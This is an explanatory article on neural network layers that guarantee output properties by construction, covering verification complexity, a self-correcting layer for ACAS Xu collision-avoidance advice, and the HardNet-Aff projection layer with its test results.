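# Neural network layers with built-in safety guarantees

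## What it means for a layer to carry a guarantee

Some neural networks contain a layer whose output provably meets a stated requirement, whatever parameters the network learns. The requirement can be simple, such as keeping an output between 0 and 1, or it can have physical consequences, such as a speed limit for a robot working near people. Designers use these layers because ordinary training gives no assurance about any single output, and proving properties of a trained network is often too slow.

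A neural network is a function built from simpler functions, called layers, applied one after another. In the standard form, which *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) sets out, a layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix A, adds a list b, and applies a fixed function f, called the activation. Its output, f(Ax + b), becomes the next layer's input. The entries of A and b are the weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples, while the activations and the arrangement of layers, which the designer chooses, stay fixed.

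Developers then usually measure accuracy on examples held back from training. A toy network from Bollig's lecture notes shows how little this can prove. It has two inputs and three hidden units, and with one choice of weights it computes the larger input exactly. With another choice it returns 3.049 for the pair (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Anyone who tried those three pairs would conclude that it finds the maximum to within 2 per cent. But for (−5, −3) all three hidden units output zero, so the network returns its constant term, 0.07, instead of −3, an error that no number of tests on positive pairs would reveal.

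Image classifiers have the same problem, over a far larger space of possible inputs. Attackers can often find changes to a picture that are invisible on a display but flip the predicted class. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), these changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a test on ordinary noisy pictures will tend to miss them.

### Stating the property

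A proof about a network needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the network's output must satisfy, often in the form "if the input meets P, the output meets Q". Correctness, which is usually what people want most, cannot be specified this way because nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a cat. Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need a network. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, likewise calls full correctness an unrealistic goal, but points out that narrower properties have exact definitions. For example, a small change to a photograph should not change its label, and a network that places object A on B, and B on C, should not also place C on A.

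A designer can treat a specification as a soft constraint, which only adds a penalty during training when an output breaks it, or as a hard constraint, which the network enforces on every output. The strongest hard constraint is a guarantee by construction, a property that holds for every value of the trainable weights because of how the layer is built. For a network f_θ with weights θ, an input condition P and an output condition Q, this means that for all θ and all x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f_θ(x)) holds.

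A checker is sound if everything it declares safe is safe. The checker may be a separate program that examines a finished network, or a few lines of code inside a layer. A checker that never approves anything is sound but useless, so researchers also ask for completeness, which *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines as producing a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

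### Guarantees that ordinary layers already carry

Several common components guarantee a property of their output by construction. The sigmoid function turns any number z into 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since e^(−z) is always positive, the denominator exceeds 1, and the result lies strictly between 0 and 1. The softmax function, the usual last step of a classifier, turns a list of scores z₁, …, zₙ into the values e^(zᵢ)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)). Each value is positive, and the numerators add up to the denominator, so the values sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns max(0, z), which cannot be negative.

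Each of these arguments holds for any number z. The weights affect the value of z, but the proof does not depend on that value, so the property holds however the network is trained. The guarantee covers only that layer's output. A ReLU in the middle of a network does not guarantee that the final output is nonnegative, because later layers can multiply by negative weights.

Such guarantees can also be worthless. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives the example of a network whose output must stay below 1. The network could satisfy this constraint by returning the same small constant for every input, but it would learn nothing. So the interesting designs enforce a property and still let the network learn the functions that satisfy it.

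### Penalties, verification and construction

The most common way to discourage bad outputs is a penalty. Training then minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of the constraint violation, averaged over the training examples. It can accept a small violation that lowers the error enough, and the average includes no inputs outside the training set. Min and Azizan stress that penalties therefore don't guarantee that the constraints hold, especially on inputs far from the training data. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) makes the same point about networks in use.

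Verification starts after training. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets P but whose output violates Q. If it can show that none exists, the specification holds for that network. The search is hard because each ReLU unit can be either active, passing its value on, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check for a counterexample. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

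Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no clever shortcut is likely to avoid this in general, because the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. That places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Write true as 1, false as 0 and "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU unit suffices to compute

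y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of these values equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. A fast method for deciding whether the network can output that number would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT.

A difficulty remains because network inputs are real numbers. If every variable is 0.5, every clause outputs 1 and every puzzle looks solvable. Katz and colleagues added a component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and requires a result between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 the result is 0, which passes. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that the construction therefore admits real-valued solutions that match no true-or-false assignment. They also found a gap in the other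 half of the proof and repaired both, so the theorem stands. They showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved it NP-complete even for deep networks with a single input and four neurons per layer. For those networks, deciding whether every input satisfies the specification is coNP-complete, which means that a "no" answer can be checked quickly but a "yes" answer probably can't.

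These are statements about worst cases, and verifiers do much better on many real ones. Reluplex proved properties of 300-unit networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool in the field's annual contest settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but most were far smaller, and many of the problems concerned only a small region around one input. Harder problems are common. In tests by one benchmark's creators, the same tool left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers open after 1,000 seconds each; for one of the six classifiers, the share was 14 per cent. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*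 (2026) describes all existing verifiers as tractable only for networks far smaller than a modern foundation model, the kind of large, general-purpose network behind today's chatbots.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from one highly ranked competition entrant that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples and optimises over inputs and reports that a property holds when the outputs it has found stay within bounds. Its developer describes those verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, which is also true of testing in general.

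Even a flawless proof about a trained network covers only one set of weights, so it no longer applies after further training. If verification fails, the network can be retrained and checked again, but Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) note in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that this loop is not guaranteed to end. When the guarantee is built into a layer, someone proves the property once, for all weights, before training begins, and the proof usually doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the network. However, someone must first find a practical layer that enforces the property, and no such layer is known for many properties.

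### Three mechanisms

The most direct way to build in a guarantee is to correct the output. An ordinary network, called the backbone, produces a raw output, and an enforcement layer changes it where needed to meet the specification. The outputs that satisfy the constraints for a given input form the feasible set. ReLU is a simple enforcement layer that keeps outputs non-negative. It turns −3 into 0, the nearest non-negative number, and leaves 3 unchanged. Leino and colleagues correct the output of an aircraft collision-avoidance network in a similar way, by reordering its advice.

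Correction fails if the feasible set is empty, so a designer has to prove that it never is or decide what happens when it is. When the constraints are complicated, the layer has to approach the feasible set in repeated steps. *ShardNet* (2026) points out that such procedures are only guaranteed to come within some tolerance of the constraints, so violations can still occur. A method that its inventors call "hard" may therefore have a weaker guarantee than the word suggests.

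Some properties concern how outputs at different inputs relate to each other, and constraining the weights is often an easier way to guarantee these. For example, a network that estimates fire risk from temperature and smoke should never lower its output when either input rises. If every entry of every weight matrix A is non-negative and every activation is non-decreasing, each layer preserves order, and so does the whole network. To keep training unrestricted, the designer can let it adjust a matrix V freely and use the squares of V's entries as the entries of A, so that every value of V yields a valid network. Brau and colleagues describe a large family of designs that apply this strategy to sensitivity by capping the factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs.

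The remaining mechanism is to attach a certificate to each prediction and abstain when the certificate fails. It suits properties such as robustness that cannot hold for every input. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between them, and inputs close to that boundary cannot be robust. Along with its prediction, the network can compute a radius within which no change to the input can change the prediction, and decline to answer when the radius is too small. The guarantee is then that the certificate is true, so the soundness of the code that computes it is critical. Certificates often rely on constrained weights, which make the radius quick to compute. When the network abstains, a person or fallback system has to take over. Leino and colleagues reject abstention as a routine response for unmanned aircraft, where stopping the computation in flight is unacceptable.

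### Four questions for every guarantee

A hospital infusion pump might use a neural network to set the flow rate of a drug. To ensure that the rate never exceeds 10 millilitres an hour, the designers make the final layer output 10 × sigmoid(z). Four questions help clarify what this design, or any other, does and does not guarantee.

- Which property? The rate lies between 0 and 10. Nothing limits how abruptly it may change from one minute to the next.
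- For which inputs? All lists of real numbers, including sensor readings that no living patient could produce. Many guarantees are narrower than this and hold only where P does.
- Under which assumptions about the world? The pump must deliver the rate it receives, and 10 must be a tolerable rate for this patient. Neither is a fact about the network.
- In which arithmetic? Over the real numbers the rate is strictly below 10. In 32-bit computer arithmetic the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, and the pump receives exactly 10. "At most 10" survives the rounding here and "less than 10" does not.

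The pump example also shows that meeting the specification, being correct and being safe are three different properties. If the patient needs 2 millilitres an hour and the network outputs 9, the output meets the specification but is incorrect. If 9 is the right rate for the adult whose records the network received, but a nurse has connected the pump to a child, the output meets the specification and is correct for the data supplied, but it is unsafe. A rate of 11 breaks the specification but might do a large adult no harm.

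Published work does not always distinguish a guaranteed output from a correct one. Leino and colleagues call an output safe when it satisfies the stated constraints, and they note that a safe output need not be accurate. For example, one of their aircraft rules forbids one of five pieces of advice but does not determine which of the other four is right. Where a constraint conflicts with the correct answer, their layer enforces the constraint. Similarly, certificates establish that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network has misread a stop sign, Brau and colleagues' certificate ensures only that it will misread every sufficiently similar picture of that sign in the same way.

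## A layer that reorders unsafe collision-avoidance advice

Leino and colleagues correct networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tracks another aircraft, called the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), which means no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3.

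The designers precomputed the best advisory for millions of situations and stored the results in a lookup table. According to Katz and colleagues, the table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

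Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that these networks should satisfy and tested them with their verifier, Reluplex. Many later papers on verification and repair use the same ten.

| Property | If the intruder is … | Then … | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant and much slower | COC scores at most 1500 | 45 | held on 41, 4 undecided |
| 2 | distant and much slower | COC does not have the worst score | 36 | failed on 35 |
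| 3 | straight ahead and approaching | the advice is not COC | 42 | held |
| 4 | straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | the advice is not COC | 42 | held |
| 5 | near and approaching from the left | the advice is strong right | 1 | held |
| 6 | sufficiently far away | the advice is COC | 1 | held |
| 7 | well separated vertically | the advice is not a strong turn | 1 | undecided |
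| 8 | well separated vertically, after a "weak left" | the advice is COC or weak left | 1 | failed |
| 9 | nearby, after a "weak right" | the advice is strong left | 1 | held |
| 10 | far away, after a "strong left" | the advice is COC | 1 | held |

("Ownship" is the aviation term for the aircraft that carries the system. The formal versions replace words such as "distant" and "near" with exact numerical ranges.)

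### Rules about rankings

Leino and colleagues' layer enforces what they call safe-ordering constraints. Each constraint has the form "if P(x), then Q(y)". The precondition P is a statement about the input x that a program can decide. The postcondition Q combines comparisons between scores, such as yᵢ < yⱼ, using "and" and "or". If y₀ is the score for COC, property 2 becomes:

if distance ≥ 55,947.691 feet, own speed ≥ 1,145 feet per second and intruder speed ≤ 60 feet per second, then y₀ < y₁ or y₀ < y₂ or y₀ < y₃ or y₀ < y₄.

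Nine of the ten properties fit this form. Property 1 doesn't, because it caps the value of a score, and numeric limits on outputs need a different kind of layer.

The self-correcting layer sits after the last layer of an ordinary classifier and receives both the input x and the raw scores y. For a classifier that picks the class with the highest score, it works as follows.

1. It evaluates every precondition at x and joins the postconditions of the constraints that apply with "and". The result is the active postcondition.
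2. It rewrites the active postcondition as a list of alternatives, called clauses. Within a clause, every comparison must hold, and one satisfied clause is enough.
3. For each clause in turn, it builds an order graph with one node per class and an arrow from i to j wherever i must outscore j. If the arrows form a cycle, the clause contradicts itself and the layer moves on. Clauses that would let the network's top class stay on top come first.
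4. For a clause without a cycle, it performs a topological sort, which lists the classes so that every arrow points down the list. Where the arrows leave a choice, the original ranking guides it.
5. It gives the largest raw score to the first class on the list, the next largest to the second, and so on.
6. If every clause contains a cycle, no ranking can satisfy the constraints, and the layer abstains.

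In Leino and colleagues' example, the layer changes the raw scores [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] to [300, 900, 140, 100, 500]. A clause that requires class 0 to outscore classes 2 and 3 produces exactly this change. The raw scores rank the classes 1, 4, 2, 3, 0. The order graph has arrows from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 3, so the sort moves class 0 just above both, which gives 1, 4, 0, 2, 3 and leaves class 1 on top. Assigning the original scores in that order, from highest to lowest, gives 900 to class 1, 500 to class 4, 300 to class 0, 140 to class 2 and 100 to class 3.

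ACAS Xu chooses the advice with the lowest score, so the same change would switch the advice from class 0 to class 3. To use the layer there, a programmer has to reverse the sign of the scores or sort in the opposite direction.

### Why the guarantees hold

Leino and colleagues prove two theorems about the layer. By the safety theorem, the layer returns a ranking that satisfies the active postcondition whenever one exists, and otherwise abstains. This holds for every input and every setting of the network's weights, because the proof doesn't depend on how the network computed its scores. The layer treats each comparison in the chosen clause as an arrow from the class that must score higher to the class that must score lower. It then sorts the classes so that each arrow's start is above its end, and gives larger scores to the classes placed higher. This sort fails only if the arrows form a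 cycle, which would require a class to outscore itself, so the layer rejects only clauses that no ranking could satisfy.

The raw scores have to be distinct, because rearranging two equal numbers can't make one larger than the other. A working implementation therefore needs a way to break ties.

The transparency theorem guarantees that the corrected network predicts the original network's top class whenever at least one permissible ranking puts that class first. Such a ranking must satisfy at least one clause, and that clause's order graph has no cycle and no arrow pointing at the top class. The layer tries clauses of this kind before the others. Because they don't require any class to precede the top class, the sort leaves it first.

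The layer therefore never turns a right answer into a wrong one, provided that the right answers obey the constraints. When the network's choice breaks a constraint, the layer may still replace it with another wrong answer, because it picks the replacement using the same raw scores that produced the mistake.

For ACAS Xu, the layer never needs to abstain, because a safe ranking always exists. Each of the nine ordering properties can be satisfied on its own, and by their formal definitions, no two apply to the same input of any one network. For instance, properties 2 and 8 both cover the network for a previous "weak left" and a large vertical separation, but property 2 applies only when the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, and property 8 only when it is at least 600. A designer who adds rules would have to repeat this check, since contradictory rules that apply to the same input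 would leave the aircraft without advice.

### Tests against safety-trained networks

Leino and colleagues compared their layer mainly with ART, a training method from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019). ART computes bounds that contain every output the network could produce from a whole box of possible inputs. It then scores the box by how badly the worst point within those bounds would break the property, and training reduces this score along with the ordinary error. If the score reaches zero, the property holds throughout the box. Bounds on large boxes are loose, so ART keeps splitting the boxes with the worst scores.

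Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object. The network must report anything ahead that is stationary or approaching. At first, the bounds allow "report" to score as low as −4.25 and "ignore" as high as 7.625, so they cannot prove that it always reports these objects. After 11 rounds of training, with the input region cut into 76 boxes, the measured violation is zero. Lin and colleagues call such a network correct by construction, although the proof covers only its final weights. Unlike a network with a correcting layer, the finished network needs no extra computation when it runs.

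Leino and colleagues' layer made all 36 ACAS Xu networks with known violations safe, with 100 per cent accuracy. They put ART's accuracy at 94.4 per cent, which seems to be a mistake. Lin and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 96.10 per cent for the full ART method, which also made all 36 networks safe. Their figure of 94.45 per cent is for ART without box splitting, and that version left some networks unsafe.

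A second test used a network that predicts from six numbers whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each of its 500 properties requires a safety margin around one data point. The original network satisfied 328 of them. ART raised this to 481 but reduced accuracy from 99.87 to 96.83 per cent. With the self-correcting layer, the network satisfied all 500.

The largest networks in the tests classify pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The constraint requires related classes to be ranked together, and the original network violated it on about 98 per cent of inputs. This is a good test of whether the layer can handle frequent corrections and many classes, though the high violation rate means the original network was clearly not trained to follow the constraint.

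Across all these tests, the layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per prediction. On the CIFAR-100 networks, this was 6 to 12 times as long as the prediction itself. The added time depends on the constraints and the number of classes, not on the size of the network, so it should be smallest relative to prediction time in a large network with few classes. Complicated constraints can require a lot of computation. For example, ten active postconditions with four alternatives each can expand into 4¹⁰ clauses, or about a million.

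Because the layer only rearranges scores, the error signal can also pass back through it during training. Leino and colleagues tried this and found no clear gain over attaching the layer to an already trained network.

### What the accuracy figure measured

The 100 per cent accuracy on ACAS Xu is weaker evidence than it appears. The original training and test data are not public, so Lin and colleagues drew 5,000 random test inputs for each network and used the original network's own answers as the labels. Leino and colleagues also took their labels from the original networks. Any layer that leaves the winning advisory unchanged therefore scores 100 per cent, and none of the test inputs required the layer to change it.

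Random inputs would rarely make the layer reorder the advice. If the ranges in property 7 represent the whole input space, the region where property 3 applies fills about one part in 40 million of it. The region for property 8 is much larger, about one part in 900, but that property applies to only one network.

Property 2 accounts for most of the unsafe networks, and it requires only that COC not have the worst of the five scores. Swapping the two worst scores fixes a violation without changing which advisory is chosen. So for most of the networks in the "36 of 36" result, the violations didn't affect the advice an aircraft would receive. Katz and colleagues had already noted that the violations of property 2 were later judged "acceptable behavior". The networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

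The original networks are also a poor substitute for the right answers. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the lookup tables. The networks matched 92 to 99 per cent of the COC entries, but only 57 to 70 per cent of those that call for a turn. A system that agreed perfectly with these networks would therefore repeat many of their errors. Researchers who repair a network's weights have the same problem. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) scores repaired networks by comparing them with the originals, after removing known counterexamples.

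Whether the properties agree with the tables matters more than the 100 per cent, because the layer preserves correct advice only if they do. Boniol and colleagues report that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 fail on some of the tables. But their representation of the tables keeps only the winning advisory, so it can't test properties 1 and 2, which are about scores. Properties 5 and 7 fail only after previous advisories that Katz and colleagues never meant them to cover. Within their original scope, properties 3 to 10 all hold on the tables, so the layer should do no damage where a network already agrees with its table.

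The layer is most useful for property 8. The table satisfies this property, but Reluplex found an input where the network violates it and disagrees with the table. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. The self-correcting layer would remove every violation of the property at once, though it might still choose the wrong one of the two permitted advisories.

### From a few rules to a full table of answers

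The layer has to determine from the input alone whether a rule applies. This is easy when the inputs are distances and speeds, but a rule such as "if the picture shows a pedestrian, rank braking first" would need a second classifier to detect the pedestrian, and the guarantee would then depend on that classifier being right.

The same limit explains the result on the 500 collision properties. Each property applies only when the input lies within a given distance of a listed point, which a program can check. Inside those 500 regions, the layer enforces the listed answer, overruling the network where necessary. A new encounter outside them gets no protection, and nothing in the result suggests that the network is robust there.

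In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) extend run-time correction by combining a network with a stored table of its mistakes. They run the network on every entry of the original lookup table and save the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In operation, a saved advisory overrides the network. A worse network needs a larger table of exceptions, but the combined system always agrees with the original lookup table.

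Christensen and colleagues tested this on two simplified, open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. The horizontal system has the same five advisories as ACAS Xu but fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Each of its 40 networks covers 53,792 table entries, while each of the vertical system's nine networks covers about 4 million. The best designs got at least 97 per cent of entries right. With the exceptions included, the horizontal system was almost a thousand times smaller than its tables and the vertical one more than ten times smaller. They trained and tested the networks on every entry, which is reasonable here because each network only has to compress a known table, though testing on training data would normally be a serious error.

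This guarantee is much stronger than obeying nine rules, since it determines the advice for every entry in the table. But it requires the complete table, whereas Leino and colleagues' layer needs only the rules. It also covers only the grid of inputs listed in the table. If the software first rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, as Boniol and colleagues describe for the ACAS Xu tables, every encounter falls on the grid. A network that receives unrounded measurements could still err between grid points.

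An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, did cover the gaps. It divided the input space into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each one, and stored the table's answers for every box where the proof failed. But it addressed a narrower problem, with a single pair of speeds and no time left before the loss of vertical separation.

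Boniol and colleagues question whether ACAS Xu needs neural networks. They convert each table into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated patterns only once. This shrinks each of the five tables from 944 megabytes to less than 3 and reproduces every advisory exactly. On a desktop computer, the diagrams took an average of 0.45 microseconds per query, compared with 1.58 for the networks. However, the diagrams discard the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to handle several intruders at once. For a single intruder, the case for a network plus a correcting layer now looks weak. The layer makes more sense for tasks where people can write down some rules but don't have a full table of correct answers.

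Satisfying all ten properties would not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns a single output, while a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks' advice and the aircraft's motion together by dividing the possible states into small cells and working backwards from collisions. They found encounters in which the original networks' advice leads to a collision. To rule out such collisions, a safety layer needs a model of the aircraft's motion, like the motion models in shields built for robot and vehicle controllers.

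## A closed-form layer for linear limits on outputs

A linear limit requires a weighted sum of the outputs not to exceed a given number. For example, two generators may together supply at most 100 megawatts. The simplest kind caps a single output, as in Property 1 of ACAS Xu, the one that Leino and colleagues' layer can't enforce, which caps a score at 1500. For many sets of linear limits, an enforcement layer can compute a permitted output with a single formula, without search or repeated steps.

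### One limit

Write the backbone's output as a list of numbers f and the limit as aᵀy ≤ b, where aᵀy is short for a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ. The outputs that satisfy the limit lie on one side of a flat boundary. If f is on the wrong side, the shortest way to the boundary is straight towards it, in the direction opposite to a. Moving from f to f − ta changes the weighted sum from aᵀf to aᵀf − t‖a‖², where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Setting the new sum equal to b gives t = (aᵀf − b)/‖a‖². If f already satisfies the limit, t should be zero, and a ReLU takes care of that:

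y = f − a · ReLU(aᵀf − b) / ‖a‖².

The formula is an orthogonal projection, meaning that it moves f to the nearest permitted point. A move of length d can lower the weighted sum by at most ‖a‖d, so lowering it by aᵀf − b requires a move of length at least (aᵀf − b)/‖a‖, which is exactly how far the formula moves f.

For property 1, a is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and b is 1500, so the layer lowers the first score to 1500 if it is higher. This could change the advice, because the lowest score determines the advice.

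Both a and b may depend on the network's input x. In an example from Min and Azizan, the first output must be at least x times the second, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. If x = 1 and the backbone returns [3, 5], then aᵀf = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns [4, 4].

Before HardNet, Manek and Kolter (2020) used the formula in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* to learn models of motion that always settle to rest. They trained a network f to predict how a state x changes, together with a second network V that behaves like energy, in that it is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. The layer enforces ∇V(x)ᵀf(x) ≤ −αV(x), where ∇V(x) is the gradient of V and α is a positive constant. This constraint is a linear limit on f(x) for any given x, and it makes V shrink at a rate of at least αV. Manek and Kolter proved that the state then approaches rest exponentially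 fast from any starting point, for any bounded weights, so even an untrained network produces stable motion. The formula divides by ‖a‖², where a is ∇V(x) in this case, so it fails if the gradient is zero. They therefore designed V so that its gradient is zero only at the resting state.

### Several limits at once

Applying the formula to one limit after another doesn't work in general, because correcting the second can break the first. HardNet-Aff, the version of HardNet for linear limits, corrects them all in one step. It stacks the limits as the rows of a matrix A(x):

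bˡ(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ bᵘ(x).

A limit with only one side has an infinite bound on the other, and an equality has two equal bounds. Leaving out the x's, the layer returns

P(f) = f + A⁺[ReLU(bˡ − Af) − ReLU(Af − bᵘ)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The square bracket lists how much each row's value has to rise or fall to get back into its range. The matrix A⁺, called the pseudoinverse of A, converts that list into a change in the outputs. To see that the result obeys every limit, multiply it by A. Since AA⁺ = AAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the identity matrix,

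A·P(f) = Af + ReLU(bˡ − Af) − ReLU(Af − bᵘ).

In each row, the layer moves a value outside its bounds exactly to the nearest bound and leaves a value within them unchanged. This holds for any backbone output, and therefore for any weights. With a single row and no lower bound, the formula reduces to the one for a single limit.

The proof assumes that some output satisfies all the limits and that A has full row rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. AAᵀ has an inverse only if A has full row rank. Full row rank also lets the limited quantities take any combination of values, so the limits can conflict only if some lower bound exceeds its own upper bound. The formula still returns a value when this happens. For example, if the lower bound is 2 and the upper bound is 1, it adds 0.5 to a value of 1.5 and subtracts 0.5 again, returning 1.5, which breaks both limits.

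The rank condition rules out many ordinary problems because A cannot have more rows than there are outputs. Keeping each of two generators between a minimum and a maximum while matching their total to demand takes three rows for two outputs. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) applies HardNet-Aff to networks with capacity limits and conservation rules (the flow into a junction must equal the flow out). If the outputs are the flows on individual roads, capacity limits on every road use all the available rows, leaving none for a conservation rule at even one junction.

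### The cost of not taking the shortest route

HardNet-Aff leaves the value of every satisfied row unchanged, so it moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the satisfied limits. With more than one limit, this is usually not the shortest route to the feasible set.

Suppose a network has two outputs with the limits y₁ ≤ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the backbone returns (1, 0). The nearest permitted point is (0, 0), but HardNet-Aff returns (0, 1). The raw output already satisfies the second limit, with a sum of exactly 1, and HardNet-Aff preserves that sum, so it has to raise y₂ to 1 when it lowers y₁ to 0.

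This detour does little harm, but it grows as the two boundaries become closer to parallel. If the second limit is y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≤ 1, the nearest permitted point is still (0, 0). To keep y₁ + 0.01y₂ at 1 while lowering y₁ to 0, HardNet-Aff must raise y₂ to 100. The result obeys both limits, but a designer would not want a robot to receive 100 when the network's output was 0. The rank condition rules out adding a limit on y₂ itself to fix this, because that limit would be a third row for two outputs.

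When trained through the layer, the backbone should learn to avoid such jumps on inputs like the training examples, where they would produce large errors, but nothing prevents them on unfamiliar inputs.

Moving parallel to a boundary can fail altogether when limits are curved, because a curved boundary may never lead to the other limit. The boundary of a linear limit goes on forever, so a point moving alongside it eventually reaches the other limit. Min and Azizan later developed HardNet++ with two colleagues. It loosens the requirement to move in parallel and repeats the correction, but it satisfies curved limits only to within a tolerance.

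### What the approximation theorem proves

Min and Azizan prove that HardNet-Aff enforces its limits without restricting which permitted functions a network can approximate. They start from the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough ordinary network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed and bounded region of inputs. They show that the same networks followed by HardNet-Aff can come as close as desired to any such function that obeys the limits, provided A(x) varies continuously with x.

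The proof bounds how much damage the layer can do. Let g be the target function, which obeys the limits, and let f be the backbone. Since g breaks no limit, f can break them only to the extent that it differs from g. The violations are therefore no larger than ‖A‖·‖f − g‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. Converting the violations into a correction multiplies them by at most ‖A⁺‖. Adding the original error, and counting upper and lower bounds separately, gives

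‖g − P(f)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) · ‖g − f‖.

On a closed and bounded region, the factor in brackets never exceeds some number K. To get within ε of the target, the backbone only needs to be within ε/K of it, and the ordinary theorem ensures that such a backbone exists.

For an orthogonal projection, K would be 1, because moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to any point in the set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as every feasible set with linear limits does. For HardNet-Aff, K depends on ‖A⁺‖‖A‖, the condition number of A, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. The condition number is about 2.6 for the first pair of limits above and 200 for the nearly parallel pair, which makes K 401. If the right answer in that example is (0, 0), the layer turns an error of 1 into an error of 100. The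 iterative layer in *Pinet* (2025) lowers the condition number of its matrix by rescaling the rows and columns. Rescaling wouldn't help here, because HardNet-Aff returns (0, 100) however the two limits and outputs are scaled.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also doesn't specify how large the network has to be, and a particular finite network may be less accurate with the layer than without it. The theorem is unsurprising for the many targets that stay clear of their limits by a fixed margin, because a sufficiently accurate backbone never breaks those limits and the layer does nothing. It matters for targets that touch their limits, as the solutions of optimization problems often do.

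### Two tests

Min and Azizan tested the layer on fitting a curve, on an optimization problem and, in simulation, on a vehicle avoiding obstacles. In the curve test, a network with one input and one output had to learn a function from −2 to 2, using 50 training points between −1.2 and 1.2. This range has four sections, each with either an upper or a lower limit on the output. Only one limit applies at a time, so the test covers only the single-limit formula.

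They compared HardNet-Aff with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty, and DC3, an earlier method that reduces violations by repeated small corrections. They also ran the test with training points from the whole range. The table gives averages over five runs, and the error is the mean squared difference from the true curve.

| Method | Error, points from −1.2 to 1.2 | Largest violation | Error, points from whole range | Largest violation |
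|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet-Aff | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

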